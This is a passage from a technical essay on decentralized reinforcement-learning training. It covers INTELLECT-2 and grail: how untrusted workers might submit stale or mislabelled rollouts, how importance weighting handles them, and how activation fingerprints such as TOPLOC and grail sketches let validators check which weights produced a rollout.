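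A file name is no better as evidence of which weights a machine used. SYNTHETIC-2 was a later run in which outside machines generated training data with fixed models. Prime Intellect published a configuration for it that puts the model's name in the path of each uploaded file. The name shows where the file belongs, but software fills it in from a template regardless of which model the machine ran.

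INTELLECT-2 also controlled which tasks each worker attempted. Otherwise a worker could have picked easy tasks or reused ones it had already solved. The worker drew its tasks with a random number generator, which always makes the same choices when it starts from the same number, the seed. Jaghouar and colleagues computed the seed as:

seed = node address × step + number of submissions for this step

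The node address is the worker's blockchain identifier, treated as a very large number. For a toy address of 7,001, the first submission for step 44 has the seed 7,001 × 44 + 0 = 308,044, the second has 308,045, and the first submission for step 45 has 315,045. The validator knows all three inputs, so it can repeat the draw and check that the file contains the right tasks. A worker that replaces a hard task with an easy one fails this check.

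The worker also knows the inputs long before the step begins, so it can work out its tasks for step 100 while the trainer is still at step 44. It could then generate answers with version 42 and hold the files until the counter reaches step 100. The tasks and the seed would be correct, but the weights would be dozens of versions out of date. The worker could also find the steps that assign it long or difficult tasks and stay offline for them. The seed prevents a worker from choosing its tasks within a step, but it does not show when the worker generated the answers.

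One remedy would be to add to the formula a value that nobody can know in advance, such as the checksum of the version that the step requires. The checksum of version 98 doesn't exist until the trainer has produced that version, so a worker couldn't work out its tasks for step 100 before then. Jaghouar and colleagues don't describe such an addition.

### Public randomness

grail uses numbers that nobody can compute in advance. According to a mirrored copy of the README from one-covenant, the account under which grail's developers published their code, the software fetches randomness from drand, and miners mix it with the hash of the window's block. A block hash is a fixed-length number computed from a block's contents, so nobody knows it before the block exists.

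drand is a public service that continually publishes random numbers. drand aims to make them unpredictable, open to public checking and resistant to manipulation. In the documentation of MegaETH, a blockchain that also uses the service, the procedure is as follows. A group of independent participants jointly produces a digital signature for each round, every three seconds on one of drand's networks, and a hash of that signature is the random number. Nobody can know the number until enough participants have signed. Each round has only one valid signature, so even a majority acting together cannot choose between possible numbers, although it could refuse to produce one. Anyone with the group's public key can check the result.

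Grail's README gives no reason for using both drand and the block hash, but the combination has an advantage. Whoever assembles a block may be able to influence its hash, for example by changing the block's contents, but cannot influence drand. The block hash ties the result to a particular window on Bittensor.

In grail, a miner compresses each hidden state into a fingerprint by multiplying selected values by a set of coefficients and adding the results. Templar Research says the coefficients come from shared randomness and change with each window, so a miner cannot compute a window's fingerprints before that window's randomness is public. Validators also check that each rollout answers the task assigned to that miner, but Templar Research does not explain how grail draws those tasks.

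If the tasks depend on the new randomness, a miner cannot begin useful work before the window opens. If the tasks were predictable, as in INTELLECT-2, the miner could generate its answers early, save the hidden states and compute the fingerprints once the coefficients appeared. Unpredictable coefficients alone would therefore delay only the fingerprint calculation, which takes very little time.

If the tasks are also unpredictable, the validator knows that the miner generated its rollout for window 20 between the appearance of the window's randomness and the upload, within roughly six minutes. But a miner that still has the checkpoint from the end of window 18 can wait for the randomness, look up its assigned task and generate an answer with the old weights. It can then compute the fingerprint with the new coefficients, calculate the reward correctly and upload the file on time. The task,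 coefficients and timing are all correct. Only the fingerprint's values and the log-probabilities that grail's miners also report could reveal the old weights, and the validator has to recompute them with the right checkpoint.

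## What old or mislabelled rollouts do to the training update

When an old or mislabelled rollout passes the checks, the trainer learns from it like any other. The harm depends largely on where the trainer gets the probability that the generating policy gave to each token.

### The GRPO objective

For every token of an answer, GRPO computes a probability ratio:

r = π_θ(token | preceding text) / π_old(token | preceding text)

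Here π_θ is the policy with its present weights θ, which change with every update, and π_old is the policy that generated the answer. The preceding text is the task plus the answer's earlier tokens. The trainer adjusts θ to increase the average, over all tokens, of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

A is the answer's advantage and ε is a small constant, 0.2 in INTELLECT-2. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so with ε = 0.2 it turns 1.5 into 1.2 and 0.5 into 0.8. The original GRPO averages within each answer first, which gives each token of a long answer less weight, while INTELLECT-2 and grail average over the tokens directly.

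The ratio corrects for the difference between the two policies. Suppose that at some point in an answer the old policy writes "6" 20 times in 100, and the present policy would write it 30 times. Multiplying each of the 20 tokens by 30/20 = 1.5 makes them count as 30. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The denominator is the token's probability under the version that produced it, so a trainer that uses another version's probability there gives the token the wrong weight.

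Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy. In a correct answer with A = 0.75, the minimum stays at 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9 once r exceeds 1.2, and the token stops influencing the update. In a wrong answer with A = −0.25, the same happens once r falls below 0.8. But if r rises in a wrong answer, the minimum is the unclipped term, and the update lowers the token's probability more strongly as r grows.

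Jaghouar and colleagues traced sudden spikes in their training to this last case, because r can reach a hundred or more. They capped r at δ = 4, replacing r × A with min(r, δ) × A. At r = 100 and A = −0.25, the term is then −1 instead of −25. Since the capped term doesn't depend on the weights, the token no longer affects the update. This made training much more stable, although their 32-billion-parameter models still showed other instabilities.

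### INTELLECT-2 left staleness uncorrected

INTELLECT-2 computed the denominator with the policy being trained, not the one that generated the answer. In the earlier timeline, version 41 generates the answers that the trainer uses to turn version 43 into version 44. Before the first of the round's eight updates, the trainer runs version 43 over each answer and records the probability of every token, which it uses as the denominator in all eight. Jaghouar and colleagues describe this as the policy at the start of the "optimization step". They most likely mean the whole round, because recomputing the denominators before every update would have kept r at 1 and left nothing to clip.

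At the first update of the round, every ratio is therefore 1, as if version 43 had written the answers. A token whose probability rose from 0.20 under version 41 to 0.30 under version 43 gets a weight of 1 instead of 1.5. Later in the round, the ratios reflect the changes made since version 43 but not those made between versions 41 and 43.

The trainer computes the update without looking up which policy version produced a rollout, so a worker that generates with version 39 but claims version 41 cannot corrupt a denominator. The old version still determines which answers are in the batch. The team chose this design because the probabilities reported by vLLM, the program the workers used for generation, were numerically unstable. It also followed verl's method of computing the probabilities.

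verl's own documentation now warns against the shortcut. Li (2025), in *Rollout Correction*, calls it mathematically incorrect to assume that the reference policy in the denominator also generated the text, and blames the assumption for collapses in training.

Using a newer policy in the denominator probably also produces more extreme ratios. A token that version 41 generated with probability 0.05 might have a probability of only 0.001 under version 43. If the round's updates raise that to 0.005, r is 5, which exceeds δ, even though the token is only a tenth as probable as it was under version 41.

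### Weighting by the version that wrote the answer

PRIME-RL has since changed its loss. Prime Intellect now gives each token the term

min(π / μ, δ) × A

where π is the present policy and μ is the policy that generated the rollout. The token in the example gets its weight of 1.5. The clip to the range around 1 is gone, and δ caps the ratio for correct and wrong answers alike.

A trainer that keeps the GRPO clip and puts the producing version in the denominator runs into a different problem. The example token has a ratio of 1.5 before the round begins. That is already above 1.2, so if the answer is correct, the token gets no push at all. verl avoids this by splitting the ratio in two:

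w = π_old / π_rollout and r = π_θ / π_old

In verl's notation, π_rollout is the policy that generated the text and π_old is the policy at the start of the round. The first ratio, w, is π_old/π_rollout, which here is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 and stays fixed. The second ratio, r, divides the current policy's probability by π_old's. It starts at 1, and the clip applies only to r, so the clip limits only the movement within the round. If the round raises the token's probability to 0.33, r is 1.1 and the combined weight is 1.65, the same as 0.33/0.20. verl caps w, at 2 by default, and can also drop a whole answer whose ratios fall outside set bounds. Li recommends dropping answers rather than capping their weights when those with very high weights are likely to be garbage or hostile, which is a real possibility with anonymous workers.

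Token weights correct the probability of each token given the text before it, but do not account for how likely the policy was to have written that text. An exact correction multiplies the ratios of all the tokens in the answer, and the product can become enormous. If every ratio is 1.1, the product is about 2.6 after 10 tokens and about 13,780 after 100, as Li (2025) calculates in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*. A trainer that rejects answers with large products would discard long answers and train the model to write short ones.

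grail uses one weight for the whole answer but takes the geometric mean of the token ratios, a method from an algorithm called GSPO. The weight in Li's example is then 1.1 at either length. This is no longer an exact correction. Templar Research reports that it gave smoother updates than token weights did. grail also sets its upper clipping bound a little further from 1 than the lower one, so that unlikely tokens in good answers can gain more.

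### A mislabelled rollout, worked through

Suppose a worker generates 100 answers with version 39 but labels the file 41. One token has a probability of 0.20 under version 39, 0.25 under version 41 and 0.30 under the current policy. A trainer that corrects for the producing version should weight this token by 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. If it loads version 41 because of the label, it uses 0.30/0.25 = 1.2 instead. The token's 20 occurrences in the 100 answers then count as 24 instead of 30.

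INTELLECT-2's method would count them as 20 at the start of the round, so here a wrong label does less damage than no correction, because the probability rose steadily from version to version. If it had been 0.30 under version 39, 0.20 under version 41 and 0.30 again now, the right weight would be 1, which INTELLECT-2's method gives, while a version 39 rollout mislabelled as 41 would get a weight of 1.5.

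Most tokens in a reasoning answer have a probability close to 1 under any recent version, so a wrong label should affect only a few of them. If 10 tokens in an answer of 1,000 get four fifths of their proper weight and the rest are right, an exact whole-answer weight would shrink to 0.8^10, about a tenth of its proper value, while grail's geometric mean would shrink by 0.2%. Mislabelling a rollout with a neighbouring version therefore barely affects grail's update, but the geometric mean also corrects very little when the label is right.

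The advantage can also go out of date. If version 41 solves a task 4 times in 16, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.75. If the current policy would solve it 8 times in 16, the advantage should be 0.5. Token ratios do not correct this error, though *COPC*, described below, corrects a related one.

### When the worker reports the probabilities

The trainer can compute the denominators by running the claimed version over the text, or the worker can record them during generation. Recording takes almost no extra work, and verl's correction requires it. If one operator runs the whole cluster, recording also makes the version label unnecessary. A machine that accidentally kept version 39 would record 0.20, so the weight would be 1.5 even if the file was labelled 41.

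An untrusted worker can report any probability it likes as the denominator. In the example, a worker that reports 0.01 produces a ratio of 30, which verl's default cap cuts to 2. A worker that reports 1, the highest possible probability, produces a ratio of 0.30. The worker can therefore set the weight anywhere from 0.3 to 2, when the correct weight is 1.5. Caps limit how far a worker can raise the weight, but it can still greatly reduce the weight of its own tokens, or do so only in answers that it wants the trainer to ignore.

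Validators can compare the reported probabilities with those the claimed version gives, as grail's validators do. If a rollout is mislabelled as version 41, an honest report of 0.20 disagrees with the 0.25 that version 41 gives, so the worker risks rejection. The worker can pass by running version 41 over the finished text and reporting 0.25, which gives the wrong weight of 1.2. A report that passes the check is therefore correct only if the label is.

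Even honestly reported log-probabilities vary, because training and inference programs round differently. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the two programs' log-probabilities for a token differed little on average, but the largest difference in a batch was close to 1, which means the probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7. For comparison, probabilities of 0.20 and 0.25 differ by 0.22 in log-probability.

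### How much delay training tolerates

In INTELLECT-2's ablation, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a context length of 2,048 tokens tolerated delays of up to four steps. The main run used a model 21 times as large and allowed sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, so the ablation cannot show that the larger model would have tolerated the same delay.

However, *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) trained with rollouts up to a maximum lag and found that larger limits slowed early learning, most clearly at a limit of eight. This doesn't contradict the ablation, which only tested limits up to four. Eight is also the upper end of the range that Miahi and Belilovsky cite as recommended for asynchronous training.

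How many steps old a rollout can safely be depends on the learning rate. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, refreshing the generating policy only every S updates. The largest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to 1/S. Training collapsed above that rate even though their ratio had the true generating policy in its denominator, so every rollout in effect had the right label.

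This suggests that the delay in INTELLECT-2 was mild. By the last update of a round, its rollouts were 23 updates old, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷. With Adam, the size of each update depends mostly on the learning rate, so those 23 updates would move the weights about as far as two or three updates at 3 × 10⁻⁶, the rate in Miahi and Belilovsky's sparsity tests. The comparison is rough because the stability limit depends on the model and the set-up, and because the lag in the experiments returned to zero at every refresh, whereas in INTELLECT-2 it never fell below 16.

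Song, Xu and their co-workers also found that unstable runs can improve for a long time before they fail. Among the runs that collapsed, halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of updates before the collapse. A short ablation with healthy rewards may therefore have ended before a collapse. Jaghouar and colleagues also saw late collapses in their ablations. The policy's choices first became less random, then began to grow more random after about 150 steps, and the model collapsed soon afterwards. They did not test whether staleness contributed.

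Newer methods reportedly handle longer delays. *COPC* (2026) corrects both the ratio and the advantage in a variant of PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO takes its clipping, and reports gains that persist at a lag of 64 steps. Unlike GRPO, it needs a second network to estimate expected rewards. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses why simpler corrections fall short. Stale rollouts produce large ratios that make the update noisy, and clipping the ratios replaces the noise with a systematic error. Its proposed method, GMC-GRPO, did better than the other methods compared, including in a simulated pipeline where longer answers were staler.

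Osband (2026), in *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction*, tested much longer delays on toy problems, including an image classifier that learned to recognise handwritten digits from rewards alone. Without correction, the classifier got sharply worse at delays beyond 3 updates and did no better than guessing at 1,000. Exact importance weights brought the error down to about 8%. Osband's method reached 2% error without using the generating policy's probabilities. It reduces the weight of failures to which the current policy assigns low probability, but keeps the weight of improbable successes.

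The method would suit untrusted workers because the trainer could compute everything from its own weights, leaving workers no label or report to falsify. But a correct answer from an entirely different model would also count as an improbable success and keep its weight. Osband did not test the method in a full distributed system.

### Mismatch between training and inference software

INTELLECT-2's choice to have the trainer recompute the denominators looks riskier in experiments without stale weights. The study of training-inference mismatch used VeXact, a generation program whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. With VeXact, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained by GRPO kept a reward of about 0.93. With vLLM and recomputed denominators, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. When the denominators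 were the probabilities reported by vLLM, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. Capping the importance weights and also rejecting whole answers came close to the VeXact result.

INTELLECT-2 had the same kind of mismatch because it generated with vLLM and trained with other software. Its model, learning rate and limits on update size were different, and its main runs ended without a reported collapse. The experiment still shows that correct version labels alone do not make recomputed denominators safe.

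Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a small mismatch can grow. Suppose the trainer's model gives "6" and "7" a probability of 0.5 each at some point, while the copy that generates the answers gives 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose also that every answer earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. In 100 answers, the trainer pushes "6" up 60 times and "7" up 40 times, and ends up favouring "6". The next copy starts from these new weights and adds its own bias, so the error builds from round to round. Marek and Ryabinin call this drift and separate it from the useful part of the update:

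expected update = E[R] × s̄ + Cov(R, s)

R is the reward or advantage, s is the direction that makes the sampled token more probable, and s̄ is the average of s over the tokens that the generating copy would sample. The first term is the drift, which is zero when the two policies agree. The second is the signal, the extent to which some tokens lead to higher rewards than others. GRPO's group averages reduce the drift but don't remove it, because the expected advantage at a given point in an answer is usually not zero.

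Importance weights remove this drift. In the example they are 0.5/0.6 for "6" and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for "7", so the two tokens count 50 times each. If the trainer caps weights at 1.2, "7" counts only 48 times and some drift remains. Marek and Ryabinin instead subtract the drift directly, but the trainer then needs the generating copy's probabilities for its 128 most likely tokens at every position. Outside workers would have to report all of these, and validators would have to check 128 numbers per token instead of one.

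In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model with INTELLECT-2's mathematics data, training with a mildly quantized copy of the model stayed stable for 800 steps without correction. Heavier quantization made training less stable.

### When a worker chooses the version

In the delay experiments, the schedule determined each rollout's age. A worker that picks its own policy version can use an older one than the schedule allowed, and can use different versions for different tasks.

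A loss like INTELLECT-2's doesn't use the version label, so an answer from four rounds ago has the same effect on the update whether it is labelled correctly or as newer. The evidence on delay therefore also applies to mislabelled rollouts, within the range tested. For a loss that uses the producing version's probabilities to weight answers, the results hold only if the trainer has the right probabilities, so COPC's 64-step result is weak evidence about workers that misreport theirs.

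Beyond the tested range, the harm depends on how much the model has learned since the old version. INTELLECT-2 started from a strong model and improved slightly, so even answers from its starting weights would have been of similar quality. grail's model started at a success rate of about 3%, so late in its run a miner still using the first checkpoint would have sent almost only wrong answers. The trainer would have discarded many of them, because it drops groups in which every answer has the same reward. It also receives three to four times as many rollouts as it can use and favours groups with more reward per token. Templar Research designed these filters to find useful training data based on rewards, so they would not remove old answers that happen to be good.

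A worker can also choose which rollout to submit based on the results, and then no version label is correct. Suppose two saved versions each solve a task half the time. If the worker tries both and submits a correct answer whenever it has one, its answers are correct three quarters of the time. Neither version has that success rate, so weighting by either version's probabilities cannot undo the selection.

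Marek and Ryabinin's results apply most directly to a worker that always runs the same quantized copy, because its bias has the same direction in every round. But every rollout in their experiments came from the altered copy, whereas one worker among many would supply only part of a batch. Osband's simplest test, a choice among 100 options, mixed random choices into otherwise normal data. His analysis shows that the noise these choices add to an uncorrected update grows in proportion to their share of the data. If the same holds for language models, a worker that supplies 2% of the batch adds about a fiftieth of the noise it would add by supplying all of it.

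## How a validator checks which weights produced a rollout

To check an activation fingerprint, a validator loads the weights of the claimed version, runs one prefill over the task and the answer, and compares the result with the fingerprint the worker sent. If the worker ran the same weights over the same text, the two should nearly match. Because the validator processes the worker's submitted text instead of regenerating the answer, a rounding difference at the tenth token has little effect on the five-hundredth.

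The fingerprint contains no version number, so only the validator's choice of weights links a rollout to a version. If a validator loaded version 39 by mistake, it would accept a rollout labelled 41 that a worker had generated with version 39.

INTELLECT-2 used a fingerprint called TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), and grail used its own fingerprint, which borrows from TOPLOC. Neither fingerprint is a mathematical proof, as a cryptographic proof of inference would be, and neither INTELLECT-2 nor grail used such a proof. *TOPLOC* compares its method with one cryptographic system, zkLLM, which needed minutes for every generated token. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer system.

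### Why honest machines disagree

Hidden states can differ slightly between machines running the same weights, so the worker can't just send a SHA-256 hash of them for the validator to compare with its own. A GPU rounds the result of nearly every operation, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the total. For example, BF16 values between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart. A machine that computes 1 + 1/256 + 1/256 from left to right first gets 1 + 1/256, which is halfway between two BF16 values and rounds down to 1. Adding the other 1/256 gives 1 again. A machine that adds the two fractions first gets 1/128, and then 1.0078125, which BF16 can represent exactly. GPU programs usually add in a more precise format and round later, which reduces these differences but doesn't eliminate them.

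The order of addition can differ even when the worker is honest. Different GPUs split a large matrix multiplication into differently shaped blocks, and the same GPU may change the shapes when it processes more answers at once. Programmers can choose between several attention kernels, programs for the step in which each token uses information from earlier ones, and these add the same terms in different orders. Splitting the model over several cards also changes the order. The validator processes all the tokens together, whereas the worker produced them one at a time, so the results can differ slightly even on the same GPU with the same weights.

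A fingerprint therefore needs similar hidden states to give similar codes, a property that computer scientists call locality-sensitive hashing.

Rounding also causes much larger relative errors in some values than in others. Each number in a hidden state is a sum of many positive and negative terms. Suppose two of these terms are 64.5 and −64, and another GPU rounds the 64.5 to 65. The sum is 0.5 on one machine and 1 on the other. If the second term were +64, the sums would be 128.5 and 129, which differ by less than half a percent. Small values often result from large terms cancelling, and they still contain the rounding errors of those terms. Ong and colleagues therefore build the fingerprint only from the values with the largest magnitudes.

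### What TOPLOC sends

TOPLOC makes one fingerprint for every 32 generated tokens, using the hidden states from the model's last layer. A substitution in any layer can affect these states, and the worker has to compute them anyway. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models tested, has 4,096 values in each hidden state, so 32 tokens give 131,072 values, or 262 KB in BF16. TOPLOC lays them out in one row and picks the 128 largest in magnitude, about one in a thousand.

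The validator needs to know the position of each of these values in the row. Sending 128 positions alongside the 128 values would make the fingerprint several times longer, so TOPLOC encodes the positions in a polynomial.

As a toy example, suppose the row has ten values, at positions 0 to 9, and the worker chooses the k = 3 largest, which are 12 at position 1, 9 at position 4 and 7 at position 8. The worker first looks for an injective modulus, a divisor that leaves a different remainder for each chosen position, starting at the largest divisor allowed, say 7, and working down. Dividing 1, 4 and 8 by 7 leaves 1, 4 and 1, so positions 1 and 8 collide. Dividing them by 6 leaves 1, 4 and 2, so the worker uses 6. In the real scheme, the values are BF16 numbers whose 16 bits are read as integers, and the modulus reduces positions that can exceed 65,535 to numbers that fit into 16 bits.

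The worker then finds the polynomial that gives the right value at each remainder. All arithmetic takes place modulo a prime, here 17, which means that only the remainder after division by 17 counts. The result is

P(x) = 4 + 6x + 2x²

P(1) is 12 and matches directly. P(2) is 24, which leaves 7, and P(4) is 60, which leaves 9. The fingerprint consists of the divisor 6 and the coefficients 4, 6 and 2, with no list of positions.

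The validator runs its own prefill and finds the three largest values. If the worker was honest, they should again be at positions 1, 4 and 8, perhaps with values 12, 10 and 7. The validator divides the positions by 6 and evaluates P at the remainders, which gives 12, 9 and 7. The only difference is small, 9 instead of 10. A different model might have its largest values at positions 0, 4 and 7, say 11, 13 and 8. The remainders are then 0, 4 and 1, and P gives 4, 9 and 12, none of which agrees with the corresponding value. The 4 has no meaning because the worker never stored a value for position 0.

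With 128 values, the polynomial has 128 coefficients of two bytes each and the divisor takes another two, so each fingerprint is 258 bytes. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that is about a thousandth of the size of the hidden states. A 3,000-token answer needs 94 fingerprints, or 24 KB. For 4,096 such answers, the size of INTELLECT-2's batch, workers would upload about 100 MB of fingerprints per round, compared with about 100 GB if they uploaded the hidden states.

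### How the validator compares the values

A BF16 number consists of a sign, an exponent and a mantissa. The exponent determines which power of two the number lies above, and the mantissa places it on one of 128 steps between that power and the next. For example, 40.25 and 42 have the same exponent because both lie between 32 and 64, where each step is 0.25. Their mantissas are 33 and 40, seven steps apart.

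At each of its 128 positions, the validator checks whether its own value and the polynomial's value have the same exponent. If they do, it records how many steps apart the mantissas are. For BF16, Ong and colleagues accept an interval if at most 38 of the 128 exponents disagree, the mean mantissa difference is at most 10 steps, and the median is at most 8. Two unrelated mantissas would differ by about 43 steps on average.

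Honest workers need some of the 38 allowed mismatches. The numbers 63.75 and 64 are adjacent in BF16, but 63.75 has the exponent for 32 to 64 and 64 has the exponent for 64 to 128, so even the smallest possible rounding difference can produce a mismatch. The cut-off after the 128th value causes more mismatches. Suppose that in the toy example position 6 holds a value just under 7 on the worker's machine and just over 7 on the validator's. The validator then has position 6 among its top three instead of position 8. The remainder of 6 is 0, P(0) is 4, and the comparison fails even though both machines ran the same weights.

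Jaghouar and colleagues describe the check in INTELLECT-2 without giving its thresholds, so the run may have used these numbers or others.

### What the tests found

Ong and colleagues measured how far the exponents disagreed when the worker was honest and when it was not.

| Difference between worker and validator | Exponent mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the GPU type or attention kernel | at most 28 |
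| The worker had altered the prompt | at least 67 |
| The worker had run a different model | at least 125 |

The threshold of 38 falls in the gap between 28 and 67. With a different model, nearly all of the 128 exponents should disagree, because they match about as rarely as random ones would, and a random 8-bit exponent matches the right one once in 256 tries. An altered prompt is harder to catch because the weights are right and most of the text is the same. It still changes every later hidden state, since each token draws on the prompt, and more than half of the exponents disagreed even in the closest case. In reinforcement learning, this result applies to a worker that adds a hint to the task and submits the answer as if there had been no hint.

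Ong and colleagues also tested whether TOPLOC could distinguish BF16 from FP32, a 32-bit format with 23 fraction bits. They report that it could, with no wrong verdicts in any of their experiments. This helps a customer who pays for FP32 and might get BF16. In INTELLECT-2 the expected format was already BF16, so a worker looking for savings would have used 8 or 4 bits instead. Jaghouar and colleagues state that TOPLOC reliably detects quantized models, but they give no measurements with that claim.

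Every substitution in the table changes the model far more than one training step does. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the BF16 weights stay identical after one step.

The honest maximum of 28 comes from far fewer comparisons than a long run makes. An answer of 32,000 tokens has 1,000 intervals. If an honest interval exceeded the threshold only once in 100,000 times, and one bad interval were enough for rejection, about 1% of such answers would fail. This would have been a serious fault in INTELLECT-2, where the penalty was removal from the pool. Jaghouar and colleagues don't describe how many intervals had to fail before a validator rejected a file. A sensible rule would allow a few failures, because a worker with the wrong model should fail nearly every interval.

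### What the check cost in INTELLECT-2

Fingerprinting reduced the token output of INTELLECT-2's workers by about 1%. Their software copies the final hidden states as the model turns them into token probabilities. It computes a fingerprint as soon as each block of 32 tokens is complete and keeps only the fingerprint, because storing the hidden states for the whole answer would take a lot of memory. The CPU computes the fingerprints while the GPU generates the next tokens.

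Validation typically finished within a minute, while a fast worker took about 10 minutes to produce its first file. Validation was fast partly because it used prefill and partly because it checked only a random subset of the submitted data. Checks therefore took up little of the 22 minutes in which a batch accumulated.

The validators need their own hardware, though. A prefill requires the full weights in memory, just as generation does, and the hardware has to belong to someone the trainer trusts.

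### The grail proof

grail's developers wanted a smaller fingerprint that they could check at individual tokens. TOPLOC's 258 bytes per 32 tokens come to about 8 bytes per token, and a grail sketch takes 4. Templar Research describes three steps for each token position.

The miner first takes the 32 hidden-state values with the largest magnitude at that position. TOPLOC instead takes its 128 values from across 32 tokens, an average of four per token.

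It then replaces each value with a bucket number. There are 16 buckets for positive values and 16 for negative ones, numbered up to 15 in each direction. The buckets are logarithmic, so each one covers a wider range than the one below it, because hidden states contain rare outliers that can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than the typical value. Buckets of equal width would be either too coarse for ordinary values or too narrow to absorb the rounding of the outliers.

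Finally, the miner multiplies each bucket number by a coefficient between −127 and 127 and adds up the products. Because the coefficients change with each window, a miner gains nothing by copying an old fingerprint. TOPLOC doesn't use changing coefficients, so the same text and weights always give nearly the same fingerprint.

A simplified example again uses three values. Let the bucket be the power of two just below the value, so that 40 goes into bucket 5 (32 to 64), −12 into bucket −3 and 5 into bucket 2. With coefficients 100, −7 and 55, the sketch is

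100 × 5 + (−7) × (−3) + 55 × 2 = 631

If the validator finds 40.5, −12.1 and 4.95, the buckets are the same and its sketch is also 631. But if the first value were 32.1 on the miner's machine and 31.9 on the validator's, it would fall in bucket 5 for the miner and bucket 4 for the validator, and their sketches would differ by 100.

The validator therefore accepts any sketch that differs from its own by no more than a set tolerance. The first published tolerance started at 50 and rose for later positions, because Templar Research expected numerical drift to build up along the answer. When a single value crosses into the next bucket, the sketch shifts by the size of that value's coefficient. About three in five of the possible coefficients are larger than 50, so the original tolerance allowed for a crossing only when the coefficient was small.

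Templar Research reported essentially no false alarms in its experiments and made the penalty automatic. A miner whose rollout failed the proof lost about two hours, or roughly 20 windows.

### What the 148 bits measure

The developers also calculated how hard a sketch is to forge. With 32 values, buckets up to 15 and coefficients up to 127, the sum can range from −60,960 to 60,960 (32 × 15 × 127 = 60,960), which gives 121,921 possible values. Assuming an upper bound of 100 for the tolerance, the validator accepts 201 of them, the correct value and 100 on each side. A miner that picks a number at random therefore has a 201/121,921, or 0.16%, chance of passing at one position. The validator checks 16 positions, so the chance of passing all of them is 0.0016 to the 16th power, about 1 in 2^148. This is 148 bits of security, and cryptographers usually ask for 128.

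The figure is too high even for a miner that guesses blindly, because positive and negative products tend to cancel and the sums cluster around zero. A miner that always sends zero therefore does better than one that picks at random. If every bucket number had its maximum size, about 1.3% of sketches would lie within 100 of zero, which gives about 100 bits over 16 positions. Smaller bucket numbers make the sums cluster more tightly and give fewer bits. Guessing 100 bits is still infeasible.

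More importantly, a cheating miner has little reason to guess, because it can compute hidden states from whatever weights it is running. If those weights are close to the claimed version, the sums will be close too. Detection then depends on whether the sums differ by more than the tolerance, which the 148 bits don't measure.

### Both sides have to run the same software

grail narrowed the honest differences by making the two sides compute in the same way. According to one-covenant's *grail*, the repository's README page, miner and validator share the code for the forward pass and process rollouts in batches of exactly 16. The attention kernel has to match as well. Grail's *Miner Setup* warns that a miner that turns on flash attention, a faster kernel, will produce diverging sketches because the validator uses PyTorch's standard one. A release description from the same month, by erfanMhi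 (2026), in *feat(release): distributed trainer, full SGLang pipeline migration, 5k unique-rollout cap*, has both sides fixed to flash attention. The two documents can't both have been up to date, and a miner that followed the wrong one risked a ban while running the right weights.

The standard grail miner also computes its fingerprints separately from its answers. One GPU runs a fast generation program, and a second GPU uses its own copy of the model to run a prefill over the finished text. The second GPU's set-up is closer to the validator's, so the sketches agree better, but the fingerprint then reflects the weights on that GPU. If the generation program failed to load version 42 while the second GPU loaded it correctly, the sketches would match version 42 even though version 41 had chosen the tokens. In INTELLECT-2 the hidden states came from the generation run itself, at least in the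 software that Prime Intellect supplied.

The separate pass takes a lot of compute. In the developers' benchmark with a 7-billion-parameter model on eight A100 cards, four cards generated about 12 rollouts per second. According to the guide, four fingerprinting cards can process about 20 per second. Per card, a prefill was therefore less than twice as fast as generation, far below the hundredfold speedup that Jaghouar and colleagues give as TOPLOC's upper limit. The comparison favors generation, because the program speeds it up by handling hundreds of answers at once, while the fingerprinting cards also computed log-probabilities. But a grail validator has to do the same kind of pass, so checking every rollout would have taken a lot of hardware.

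The April release also replaced SHA-256 with xxh3-128 for the hash of the full weights, which grail uses to confirm that a machine holds the right checkpoint. This made hashing a 7-billion-parameter model about ten times faster. xxh3 detects accidental damage very well, but it isn't designed to resist someone deliberately constructing a second file with the same hash. grail would need its signed file lists to protect against that.

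### The April 2026 release

erfanMhi merged this release on April 9, 2026, the day on which Covenant AI announced its departure from Bittensor, so miners may never have used it for long. It changed the proof considerably.

| Setting | As first published | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Values taken per position | 32 | 16 |
| Order in which values receive coefficients | by magnitude | by place in the hidden state |
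| Base tolerance | 50 | 6,000 |
| Positions checked per rollout | 16 | at least 32 |

The README page already listed the minimum of 32 positions before the release, and the base tolerance had dropped to 30 in the meantime.

When values were ordered by magnitude, rounding could reverse the order of two that were almost equally large but had opposite signs, such as 12.1 and −12, and so swap their coefficients. With buckets 3 and −3 and coefficients −7 and 55, the pair contributes −186 in one order and 186 in the other. Ordering values by their position in the hidden state removes this problem, because rounding doesn't change their position.

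It leaves another problem, however. In the example with sketch 631, let the three values stand at places 3, 10 and 20. Suppose rounding pushes the smallest of them out of the top three and lets in a value at place 1, also in bucket 2. The new value is now first in line and takes the coefficient 100, and the other two each move along by one:

100 × 2 + (−7) × 5 + 55 × (−3) = 0

One small change at the cut-off has moved the sketch from 631 to 0. This may be why the tolerance had to grow two-hundredfold, although the developers don't give a reason in the release description. To calibrate the tolerance, they compared sketches at 545 million positions, using six models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and three types of GPU. They report 27% headroom on "the worst-case passing pair", which doesn't make clear whether all 18 combinations of model and GPU pair passed.

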